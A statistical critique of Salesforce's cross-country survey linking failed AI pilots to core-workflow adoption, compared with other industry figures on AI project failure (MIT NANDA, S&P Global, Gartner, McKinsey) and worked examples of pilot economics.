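Across the thirteen countries, the two measures are barely related. In the five countries with the highest core-workflow shares, an average of 30% of workers reported an unsuccessful pilot, compared with 26% in the five with the lowest. Salesforce says workers in the highest-adoption countries were more likely than Americans to report failed pilots. This is true of India, Japan, Germany and Mexico, but not of Italy, which ranks second on core use and where workers reported failed pilots at half the American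 rate. It is also true of Singapore, where core use is almost as rare as in the United States.

### What one outlier can do

To calculate the correlation, take each country's distance from the thirteen-country mean on both measures and multiply the two distances. India is 9.9 points above the mean on unsuccessful pilots and 5.3 above it on core use, so it contributes about +53. Italy is 15.1 points below on pilots and 4.3 above on core use, so it contributes about −65. The thirteen products add up to 53.3. Dividing by the square root of the two sums of squared distances, 590.9 for pilots and 148.8 for core use, gives

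r = 53.3 / √(590.9 × 148.8) = 0.18

If the two measures were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, more than half the time.

| Countries included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All thirteen | 0.18 |
| Without Italy | 0.59 |
| Without India | −0.02 |
| Without Italy and India | 0.45 |

Italy has so much influence because it is far from the other countries on the pilot measure, and calculating a correlation involves multiplying each country's distances from the averages. Without Italy, there is a moderately strong relationship, which chance alone would produce a little less than one time in twenty. But removing the country that fits worst strengthens almost any correlation, so an analyst needs an independent reason to do it, such as a mistranslated question. Salesforce has not reported any problem with the Italian data. Removing India instead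 leaves no relationship.

Correlating the countries' ranks, which limits how much any one country can affect the result, gives 0.33. Sampling error can also hide part of a real link, and a standard correction for it would roughly double the unranked correlation to 0.37. A real but modest relationship is therefore quite possible, but thirteen countries are too few to establish it.

Salesforce's chart makes the relationship look stronger. Its trend line rises from a core-workflow share of about 7.5% at the left edge to 13.5% at the right. The usual choice is a least-squares line, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. For these thirteen countries, that line rises only from about 9% to 12%. Leaving out Italy doesn't explain the difference, because the least-squares line would then rise from about 3% to 14%.

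Salesforce has not said how it fitted the line. It may have used data that still included Saudi Arabia, because the page's code contains a formatting rule for a Saudi label on this chart. If Saudi Arabia had, for example, 33% for unsuccessful pilots and 20% for core use, the fitted line would run from about 8.5% to 13%, close to the one Salesforce drew, and Saudi Arabia would be ahead of India on core use. But this is guesswork, and a designer may have drawn the line by eye.

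### Three countries, three explanations

Salesforce has explained the same two measures differently in different countries.

| Country | Unsuccessful pilot | Core workflow | Salesforce's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 38% | 16% | Workers use AI heavily and now reject generic tools |
| Singapore | 31% | 6% | Poor pilots hold back workers who are willing to use AI |
| United States | 26% | 4% | Workers have had too few failures, or too little chance to iterate |

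Failed pilots explain low AI use in Singapore, while a shortage of them explains it in the United States. Yet Singapore had more failures than the United States, and by Salesforce's own trend line, a country where 31% of desk workers report a failed pilot should have a core-workflow share of nearly 12%, about twice the actual figure.

Salesforce later revised the American story, dropping the remark about not failing enough. The new version says that unsuccessful pilots alone don't explain the divide, because "it's what happens next" that matters. It concludes that iteration, not perfection, "appears to be the path to graduation."

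This version of the explanation can fit all three countries if Indian workers failed and kept going, Singaporeans failed and gave up, and Americans had fewer failures to learn from. But it now depends entirely on persistence, and Salesforce has published no measure of what workers or employers did after a pilot failed. Without one, persistence could explain any case of high use, and a lack of it any case of low use, regardless of how many pilots failed. Italy still needs a separate explanation.

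The revised text also adds a sequence of events. In the May version, workers in high-adoption countries had "experienced" failed pilots, but in the revision they reported working through them before reaching consistent use. The chart is the same, and it doesn't show whether the failed pilots came before consistent use.

The workers' complaints don't distinguish India from Singapore either. Salesforce reports that among Singaporeans who had an unsuccessful pilot, 40% blamed generic outputs and 30% blamed a lack of business context. The Indian figures are 31% and 34%. Workers in both countries complained about context more than the global average of 22%, but one country has the highest core use and the other nearly the lowest. Indian workers were hardly more likely than the global average of 30% to blame generic outputs, the complaint Salesforce put at the centre of its Indian release.

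Some of the differences that the three stories explain may also be due to chance. With about 120 respondents per country, the gap in failures between India and Singapore is within sampling error, as is the gap between Singapore and the United States. India's lead over both in core use is too large to be sampling error.

In Australia, 29% reported an unsuccessful pilot and 9% had AI in their core workflow. A fourth release, Salesforce's *AI is Widespread in Australian Workplaces But Fragmentation is Holding Back Impact*, suggests another explanation, inconsistent tools and disconnected systems. It draws on a separate YouGov survey of 1,293 Australians in May 2026, in which 27% of workers said they juggled several AI tools. Fragmentation may well be a nuisance, but it does not obviously keep core use low. In India, 28% of workers with an unsuccessful tool or pilot also complained of too many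 different tools.

### From countries to people

Salesforce states under the chart's title that "Active AI users report more setbacks with past pilots than non-adopters". This claim is about individual workers, but each dot on the chart represents a country.

The two can point in opposite directions. Imagine 100 workers in each of two countries, with totals like those of India and the United States:

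| | Core users with a failed pilot | Other workers with a failed pilot | All workers with a failed pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 of 16 (25%) | 34 of 84 (40%) | 38% |
| Country B | 0 of 4 (0%) | 26 of 96 (27%) | 26% |

Country A has more core users and more failures, but within each country, core users report fewer failures than everyone else. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring a relationship within countries from one between countries.

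In Salesforce's Indian sample, about 19 people were core users and 46 reported an unsuccessful pilot. Anywhere from none to all 19 of the core users could be among those 46. Salesforce knows the overlap because the same people answered both questions. It may have based its subtitle on individual answers that it has not published.

### Which comes first?

Suppose Salesforce is right that active users report more setbacks. There would still be at least three explanations.

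Failed pilots may teach people how to use AI. A support team whose first chatbot gives useless answers might learn to connect it to the order records and succeed on the second attempt. The failure would then be partly responsible for the team's heavy use of AI.

Alternatively, wide use of AI may lead to failed pilots, because companies that use AI widely run more pilots and so are more likely to have at least one failure. In that case, running more bad pilots would not increase AI use.

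A third factor could increase both AI use and failed pilots. If a chief executive orders every department to adopt AI by March, staff will use it more and some hurried pilots will fail, even if nobody learns anything from them. Both figures would probably also be higher in a country where YouGov happened to question more software staff.

*Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the first explanation. It draws on interviews with 54 software developers at a large multinational company, matched in pairs by manager, programming language and seniority. One member of each pair used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot often and the other rarely, with medians of 33 and 5.5 days over eight weeks. When the tool failed, the frequent users tended to adapt and try again, while the infrequent users more often gave up quickly.

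Because the pairs shared a manager and a team, differences in management can't easily explain this contrast. But the researchers interviewed each developer only once, so persistence might result from frequent use as well as cause it, since someone who has already seen Copilot work has more reason to try again.

Miller and colleagues also found what they call a "Productivity Pressure Paradox", in which managers expect AI to make developers faster but give them no time to learn it, so the developers never acquire the skills that would save time. Pressure from managers could therefore produce many failed trials and little use, a pattern closer to Singapore's than India's.

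An experiment can establish the order of events by assigning failures first and then measuring demand for the tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, randomly assigning each person to see one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

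People bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 cents after three, and 21 cents after five. Seeing more failures made people less willing to use the tool, which is the opposite of what "not failing enough" implies.

However, the experiment did not test how people respond to their own failures, which matters most to Salesforce's argument. Participants watched someone else's failures, and the researchers withheld the results of participants' own attempts until the end so that they would not learn from them. It is also reasonable to bid less for a less reliable tool, and the drop was modest. If participants expected the error rate they had seen to continue, the value of a try fell from 45 cents to 25, but the average bid fell by only six cents.

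*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) covers a setting closer to a real office. The researchers surveyed staff at North Carolina's transport department before and at the end of an eight-week pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The 124 employees in the analysis received training throughout the pilot.

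On a five-point scale, the employees' average rating of the tool's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62, while their intention to use it hardly changed (3.80 to 3.88). They were somewhat disappointed but planned to carry on, as Salesforce's account would predict for people with good support. It is less clear that they learned anything from the disappointment, and people who intend to use a tool do not always do so.

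Shoghli and colleagues also sorted the employees into three groups by their answers before the pilot. By the end, 40% of the 35 sceptics had moved to the middle group, and 68% of the 19 enthusiasts had moved to a lower group. Some of this movement would happen without a pilot, since extreme answers are partly due to chance and tend to be less extreme the second time. The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of experience with Copilot.

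AI use can also grow without a failed pilot prompting it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that let customer-service staff choose whether to use AI suggestions in each chat. Their average daily use rose over the trial, which is consistent with people getting used to the tool. But 17.9% of those with access never used it, and 6.2% used it in every chat.

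*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that profitability followed a "J-curve", falling before it rose, at large American firms that had built AI deeply into their business processes. This is consistent with the idea that early setbacks can precede success, but the dip could come from the cost of retraining staff and rebuilding systems, even if every pilot went well.

None of these studies followed people from a failed pilot to their next attempt. Together, they make it plausible that persistence helps but failure alone does not.

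### The 500 graduates

Salesforce does have data on the 500 or so workers it describes as having "graduated" from AI pilots, meaning they have moved past experimentation and use AI as a consistent or core part of their work. Of these graduates, 76% are advocates and 63% use AI every day. In the Saudi release, published by Mid-East.Info, 69% of them called data security non-negotiable. A natural, conversational experience in the tools they already used mattered to 60%, and 57% wanted AI that understood their role and context without constant prompting. They also wanted continuing training instead of one-off demonstrations.

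The word "graduated" implies more than that description does. Someone who bought a chatbot subscription and liked it from the first day could fit the description without having taken part in a pilot. In the Singapore release, Salesforce describes the graduates' use as "deep, daily usage", although 37% of them don't use AI daily.

According to the same release, role-specific training, data security and AI built into existing workflows set the graduates apart, but enthusiasm did not. Checking this requires the same figures for workers who didn't graduate. Suppose 400 of the 500 graduates had received training, and so had 800 of the other 1,000 workers. Then a third of both the trained and the untrained workers would have graduated, and training would have made no visible difference.

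The finding that 69% insist on data security could be equally uninformative. People who never took to AI may care about security just as much, or more, since security concerns are a common reason to avoid AI. Salesforce also writes that the graduates "become" advocates, but a single survey can't show whether they were advocates before they started.

Salesforce has not published the most useful figures for the argument about failure, which are the share of graduates who had experienced an unsuccessful pilot and the share among the other thousand or so. With groups of this size, a gap of about five points would be statistically significant.

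### First to launch, slower to a return

Salesforce's August study of 2,025 people with a say in buying AI agents is some evidence against the advice to fail early and often. Its main finding was that the first companies to launch agents were not the fastest to see a return. According to Salesforce, professional and business services had one of the smallest shares of companies with agents in full use, but those companies reported a meaningful return after 6.5 months, the shortest time of any industry. High-tech companies were among the biggest users and took 10.1 months, compared with an average of about eight months.

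Salesforce concludes that preparation matters more than pace. Its *What 2,000 Leaders Told Us About Winning With Agentic AI* adds that 34% of organisations started with the data they had and integrated more as they went. These organisations reached a return in 8.2 months, about a month later than those that had fully unified their data first. Salesforce calls the gap modest and "not a reason to freeze".

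Other results in the study support a quicker start. Organisations with lighter oversight of their agents reached a return in 7.2 months, against 9.3 for those with heavier oversight. But 32% of organisations with below-average governance had discovered an agent operating outside its limits only after it made a consequential mistake, compared with 18% of those with above-average governance. The group with more errors therefore got its return sooner, which is closer to the American story than the headline suggests.

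Comparing industries has the same weakness as comparing countries, because an industry's average doesn't show whether its early starters or its latecomers did better. The share of companies with agents in full use is also a poor measure of who launched first. An industry where few companies have deployed agents may have tried only the easiest uses, which would bring benefits quickly regardless of preparation.

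Most of the findings describe only the 30% of respondents, about 600 people, whose organisations had fully deployed agents. Another 47% were still running pilots and 23% were evaluating. Respondents estimated all the times to a return themselves. As with the graduates, the comparison leaves out organisations that abandoned their agents, whether they had prepared carefully or rushed.

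## How does 38% compare with other counts of failed AI projects?

The best-known figure for failed AI projects is 95%, far above Salesforce's 38% for India. It comes from Project NANDA, a group that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies had spent $30–40 billion on generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

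### Where the 95% comes from

Between January and June 2025, the NANDA team interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The closest thing to a basis for the 95% is a chart that follows two kinds of tool through three stages. The two kinds are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts.

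| Share of organisations that | Custom tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted them | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented them | 5% | 40% |

The chart shows that 95% of organisations had no successful custom tool, but that includes the 80% that had never piloted one. Among the 20% that had, the failure rate was 75%. For general chatbots, the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 20%.

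The document also uses three different tests of success. A note under the chart counts a custom tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires use beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets, and mentions measuring returns six months after the pilot. In the summary, the 5% are the organisations whose tools reached production. An invoice checker that the whole accounts department uses every day would pass the summary's test but fail the appendix's if nobody had set a measurable target for it.

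Some useful tools are hard to link to profit. A head of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company told the researchers that a tool might help scientists get their equipment sooner, but that this was several steps removed from the company's results.

Challapally and colleagues do not say how many organisations the chart covers. If it covers the 52 they interviewed, 5% is two or three organisations. With three successes among 52, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2% to 16%. About ten of the 52 would have piloted a custom tool. With three successes among those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among similar organisations is 40% to 89%.

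### The critics, and MIT's reply

The 95% figure spread through a Fortune article, *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing* (Estrada, 2025). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the article described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the MIT report. He compares the headline to saying that 95% of a dating app's users have failing marriages, when most of them have never been on a date.

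Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the document several times and found no support for the claim that 95% of organisations got no return. His *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* notes that a tool can miss the "marked and sustained" standard and still bring some return. The interviewers asked executives whether they had seen a measurable return from generative AI, but the document does not report their answers. Werbach called on the project to release its data or retract the report. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) made much the same complaint about the missing evidence.

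Kimberly Allen, MIT's executive director of media relations, replied in December 2025 that MIT investigators had been involved but that the research was "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work". Challapally and colleagues had labelled the findings preliminary and called the chart's figures "directionally accurate", because the figures were based on interviews rather than company accounts.

They also had an interest in the conclusion. The document attributes failures to tools that don't learn or remember, and recommends AI agents connected by systems such as NANDA. Wiblin notes that all four authors work on AI agents in some capacity. The diagnosis may still be right, but Salesforce has a similar incentive, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

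### How Salesforce uses the 95%

In an article about why pilots stall, Srini Tallapragada, a Salesforce president, cites the 95% figure as an MIT finding. The causes he lists include vague goals, tools outside the systems where people work, missing context and late attention to governance.

In CIO&Leader's 2026 interview *95% of AI pilots fail because they are not grounded*, Mankiran Chowhan, a managing director at Salesforce India, said the pilots failed largely because they lacked "the context of enterprise data". She also described how Salesforce could supply that context.

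The NANDA document only partly supports Chowhan. It attributes failure to tools that don't adapt to a company's work or fit in with its systems, which is close to what she means by context. But one of the five "myths" it lists about AI in business is that the biggest obstacle is model quality, legal problems, data or risk. People asked to rate the barriers to expanding a pilot rated unwillingness to adopt new tools highest.

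The NANDA results are even harder to reconcile with Salesforce's claim that Indian workers are rejecting "generic AI". In the NANDA chart, the generic tools mostly succeeded and the tailored ones mostly failed. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it towards the answer she wanted. She wouldn't use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Workers may prefer a generic tool for some tasks and complain about it for others, so a pilot's result may depend on which tasks the company chose.

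### Can 95% and 38% both be true?

The two figures are compatible because 95% is the share of organisations without a successful custom tool, while 38% is the share of workers who report an unsuccessful pilot. An organisation that never ran a pilot counts towards the 95% but not the 38%.

The NANDA chart can be used to estimate, roughly, something closer to what Salesforce asked about. It shows that 15% of organisations piloted a custom tool without success (20 minus 5), and 10% piloted a general chatbot without success (50 minus 40). Between 15% and 25% therefore piloted at least one of the two without success, depending on how many organisations failed with both.

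That is below 38%, but it leaves out organisations with mixed results. A company with one successful custom tool and four failed ones counts as a success in the chart, even though its employees could truthfully report an unsuccessful pilot to Salesforce. The study behind "95% of pilots fail" could therefore easily have produced 38% with Salesforce's question.

### Abandoned projects and disappointed executives

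A survey of 1,006 respondents by the research arm of S&P Global, a financial data company, found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production had risen from 17% to 42% in a year. S&P Global's *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025) is dated 13 January of that year, so the 42% describes 2024 and earlier, although people often quote it as a result for 2025.

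This is a much stricter condition than Salesforce's. A company that stopped three of its ten projects would not be among the 42%, even though people might call those three unsuccessful. S&P Global also found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its projects between the first trial and broad adoption. At that rate, a company with two projects would have a 71% chance of scrapping at least one, if the projects' results were independent.

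Journalists have mixed up these units too. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) cited S&P Global's result as a milder figure than the 95%, but misreported it as companies abandoning 42% of generative AI pilots.

S&P Global ran the survey again, and Hanselman and Johnston (2026) discussed the results that January in *Agentic AI Use Cases*. They reported that many projects stayed in limited use, although respondents thought most projects were delivering value. Their summary gives no new figure for abandoned projects, so it doesn't show whether the 42% has gone up or down.

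The closest match to Salesforce's question is a survey by the research firm Gartner of 782 IT infrastructure and operations leaders in November and December 2025, as YouGov began its interviews for Salesforce. Gartner (2026) reports that 28% of AI use cases in this field fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, 20% failed outright, and the other 52% fell somewhere in between. According to National Technology News' *Only 28% of AI infrastructure projects meet ROI expectations, Gartner says*, 57% of the leaders had at least one failure and 77% had at least one success.

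If use cases succeed or fail independently and 20% fail, 57% of leaders would have at least one failure if each had 3.8 use cases. The same calculation for successes, with a 28% success rate, gives 4.5 use cases per leader. So about four use cases per leader would explain both results.

At the same 20% failure rate, about two pilots per employer would be enough to produce Salesforce's 38%, so the figure is not a sign that Indian pilots fail unusually often. It may be lower than Gartner's 57% simply because desk workers hear about fewer projects than the people who run them.

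Melanie Freeze, a research director at Gartner, linked many of the failures to leaders who expected AI to automate complex tasks or cut costs immediately. Leaders who succeeded mainly credited fitting AI into existing workflows and systems, and getting full support from business executives. Their point about workflows and systems supports Salesforce's advice. Unlike Salesforce, Gartner doesn't sell AI agents, though it does sell research and advice about AI.

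Genpact, which runs business processes such as invoicing for other companies, conducted a newer survey of 2,005 executives in 17 industries. Mills reports in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* that 79% had AI agents in production, but on average only 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded over the previous 24 months had delivered the expected value.

The 79% includes 27% whose agents worked only in isolated uses, and Genpact's lead author said that respondents may have counted chatbots as agents. The 51% of initiatives that had not delivered probably include some that companies had funded only a few months earlier. Whether an initiative delivers the expected value also depends on what executives expected. A tool that saves 8% of a department's time would disappoint a manager who was promised 20% but might please one who was promised 5%.

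The barrier executives named most often, at 46%, was difficulty putting saved time to use. Indian workers described different kinds of failure. If an AI assistant halves the time a support worker spends on each refund, the worker could call the pilot a success even though the company gains nothing measurable, because the team still has the same number of people and no extra work to do. Genpact sells help with redesigning such processes, and Newsweek published Mills's article with an advertisement for a Genpact-sponsored webinar.

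McKinsey, a consulting firm, used a stricter financial test in its August 2026 survey. Only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. That leaves 63% with no reported effect, well below the NANDA team's 95%.

| Survey | Figure | Who was asked | What was counted | What "failure" meant | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, India | 38% | 120 desk workers | Workers | Respondent judged that a pilot had not worked out | Last year, or ever |
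| Challapally and colleagues | 95% | 52 organisations, 153 leaders | Organisations | No successful custom tool, even if they never piloted one | January–June 2025 |
| S&P Global | 42% | 1,006 respondents | Companies | Abandoned most AI initiatives before production | To late 2024 |
| S&P Global | 46% | Same respondents | Projects | Scrapped between first trial and broad adoption | To late 2024 |
| Gartner | 20% | 782 IT infrastructure leaders | AI use cases | Failed outright | To late 2025 |
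| Gartner | 57% | Same leaders | Leaders | At least one failure | To late 2025 |
| Genpact | 51% | 2,005 executives | Funded AI initiatives | Had not delivered expected value | Previous 24 months |
| McKinsey | 63% | Companies | Companies | No reported effect on operating profit | 2026 survey |

Of the three rows that count projects, Gartner's has the lowest figure, 20%, because it includes only outright failures. Counting everything short of full success would raise it to 72%. That is closer to the figure in The National CIO Review's *Gartner: Enterprises Move Beyond AI Hype Toward Practical AI Projects*, which quotes Gartner analyst Lovelock recalling a colleague's statement that 80% of projects failed in 2025.

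Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) measures how many AI experiments reached production, not how many failed. Of more than 3,200 leaders surveyed, 25% said that at least 40% of their organisation's experiments had reached production. At most organisations, then, the majority of experiments probably have not, but some of those are still running and others may have been meant only to teach the team something.

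### How many Indian pilots go further?

According to Forrester, another research firm, 10% to 15% of AI pilots in Indian IT get past the pilot stage. IDC's worldwide average is within that range, at five pilots in production out of 37, or 13.5%. These figures suggest that India's rate is typical.

Surveys of Indian organisations make adoption look much more successful. Kyndryl, which runs IT systems for large companies, found that 56% had deployed AI broadly or embedded it in core processes, although only 25% said their workforce was ready for it. Aon, an insurance broker and consultancy, found that 43% had deployed AI and another 20% were piloting it. KPMG and the Confederation of Indian Industry found that 59% were already using AI agents.

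All these figures can be right, because an organisation needs only one success to say that it has deployed AI. Suppose each pilot independently has a 12.5% chance of going further, the middle of Forrester's range. An organisation that runs four pilots then has a 41% chance of at least one success, close to Aon's figure for deployment. With six pilots, the chance is 55%, close to Kyndryl's figure. Kyndryl's description suggests broader use than a single successful pilot, so its respondents may have run more pilots or had better results.

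But an organisation with six such pilots would almost certainly have at least one that stalled. Even if every employer had run just one pilot, 85% to 90% of workers would have had an employer whose pilot stalled, far more than 38%. Many respondents must therefore have had employers that ran no pilots, been unaware of the stalled ones, or not considered them unsuccessful.

The last possibility is quite likely for some pilots. A bank might test two document-reading tools, choose the more accurate one and drop the other. Only one of the two pilots would go further, but the staff might remember the whole exercise as a success.

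### How many pilots should fail?

A company that runs pilots should expect some to fail, since it would not need a trial if it already knew the result. The right failure rate depends on how much a pilot costs and how much a successful one earns.

Suppose an Indian bank pilots ten AI tools at 1 million rupees each, and seven fail. Each of the other three costs 4 million rupees to introduce across the bank and saves 10 million, a gain of 6 million. The three gains total 18 million rupees and the ten pilots cost 10 million, so the bank is 8 million rupees ahead despite a failure rate of 70%.

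If the bank had introduced all ten tools without pilots, it would have spent 40 million rupees to save 30 million, a loss of 10 million. Instead it gained 8 million, because the pilots showed which seven tools not to introduce.

In general, if a pilot costs c, has a chance s of succeeding and brings a gain of G after the cost of wider introduction, its expected value is

s × G − c

A pilot is worth running when its success rate, s, is greater than c / G. For this bank, c / G is 1/6, so pilots make money on average even if four in five fail. At Forrester's 10% to 15% success rate, the same programme would lose money unless the bank could run each pilot for 500,000 rupees, which would lower the success rate needed to about 8%.

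A bank that tries to keep its failure rate low can therefore be worse off. For example, if it has five ideas, with chances of success of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 20%, and pilots only the first three, the expected failure rate is 30% and the expected gain is 9.6 million rupees. Piloting all five raises the expected failure rate to 48% and the expected gain to 10.6 million rupees.

Some companies do run cheap trials. CIO Dive reports that a team at Engine, a travel platform that uses Salesforce's software, built a customer-support agent in 12 days. The same article describes a company that wanted to use AI for dozens of things. Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consultancy West Monroe, advised it to start with five that used the same data sources, so that solving a problem once would make the later projects easier. Sharing data sources lowers the average cost of a pilot, but one bad source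 could make all five fail.

Ending failing projects is as important as keeping the cost of starting them low. In a second survey, of 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million, Gartner (2026) compared companies by how they manage their AI projects. It counted a company as a high performer if it constantly tracks returns, regularly assesses its projects, and cuts or redirects funding from weak ones. These companies reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives.

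A company that follows these rules will also have more abandoned projects for its employees to remember. However, TechInformed notes that Gartner's release does not define a positive return or show that the management practices caused the results. Dropping weak projects could also raise the 81% by itself if companies left those projects out of their answers.

### The case against failing often

The bank example counts only the money spent on pilots, but failures can do other harm. Staff who test a useless tool for three months lose time and may put less effort into the next trial. If this cut the bank's success rate from 30% to 15%, its ten pilots would bring in an average of 9 million rupees and cost 10 million. More generally, dividing the original gain of 8 million rupees by the seven failures gives about 1.1 million. If the other harm from each failed pilot exceeded that amount, the programme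 would not be worth running.

Nobody has published a good estimate of that damage. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who saw more errors bid less for an AI tool, but the drop was small, and none of them had struggled with the tool for three months. Managers also lose patience. Lovelock said that when four out of five projects fail, "you start and lose a little faith." He described companies turning to AI features in software they already had, such as Salesforce's Einstein. Failed pilots can therefore bring business to large software vendors, including Salesforce, whether or not their products work better.

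Pilots that drag on are more certain to waste money. Suppose the bank's seven unsuccessful pilots each ran for a year instead of three months, at four times the cost. The total cost would rise from 10 million to 31 million rupees, and the programme would lose 13 million at the same failure rate. The clogged pipeline that Hanselman and Johnston describe may therefore be more worrying than a large number of abandoned trials.

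Channel Dive, a trade news site, reports that most technology leaders expect AI projects to survive 2026 only if they earn back their cost. It quotes advice to scrap a pilot that isn't working and start over with what the team has learned, which is painful but cheaper than continuing to fund it. This is sensible if the team did learn something, because a second pilot with the same missing data and untrained staff would probably fail too.

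The harm also depends on who sees the failure. Forty clerks can throw away a badly drafted letter, but a customer who is wrongly told that a refund is on its way may not come back. Tallapragada advises companies to start with one low-risk use, such as an internal tool for employees, and to offer AI to customers once that works. This makes early failures less harmful but more visible to the desk workers whom Salesforce surveys.
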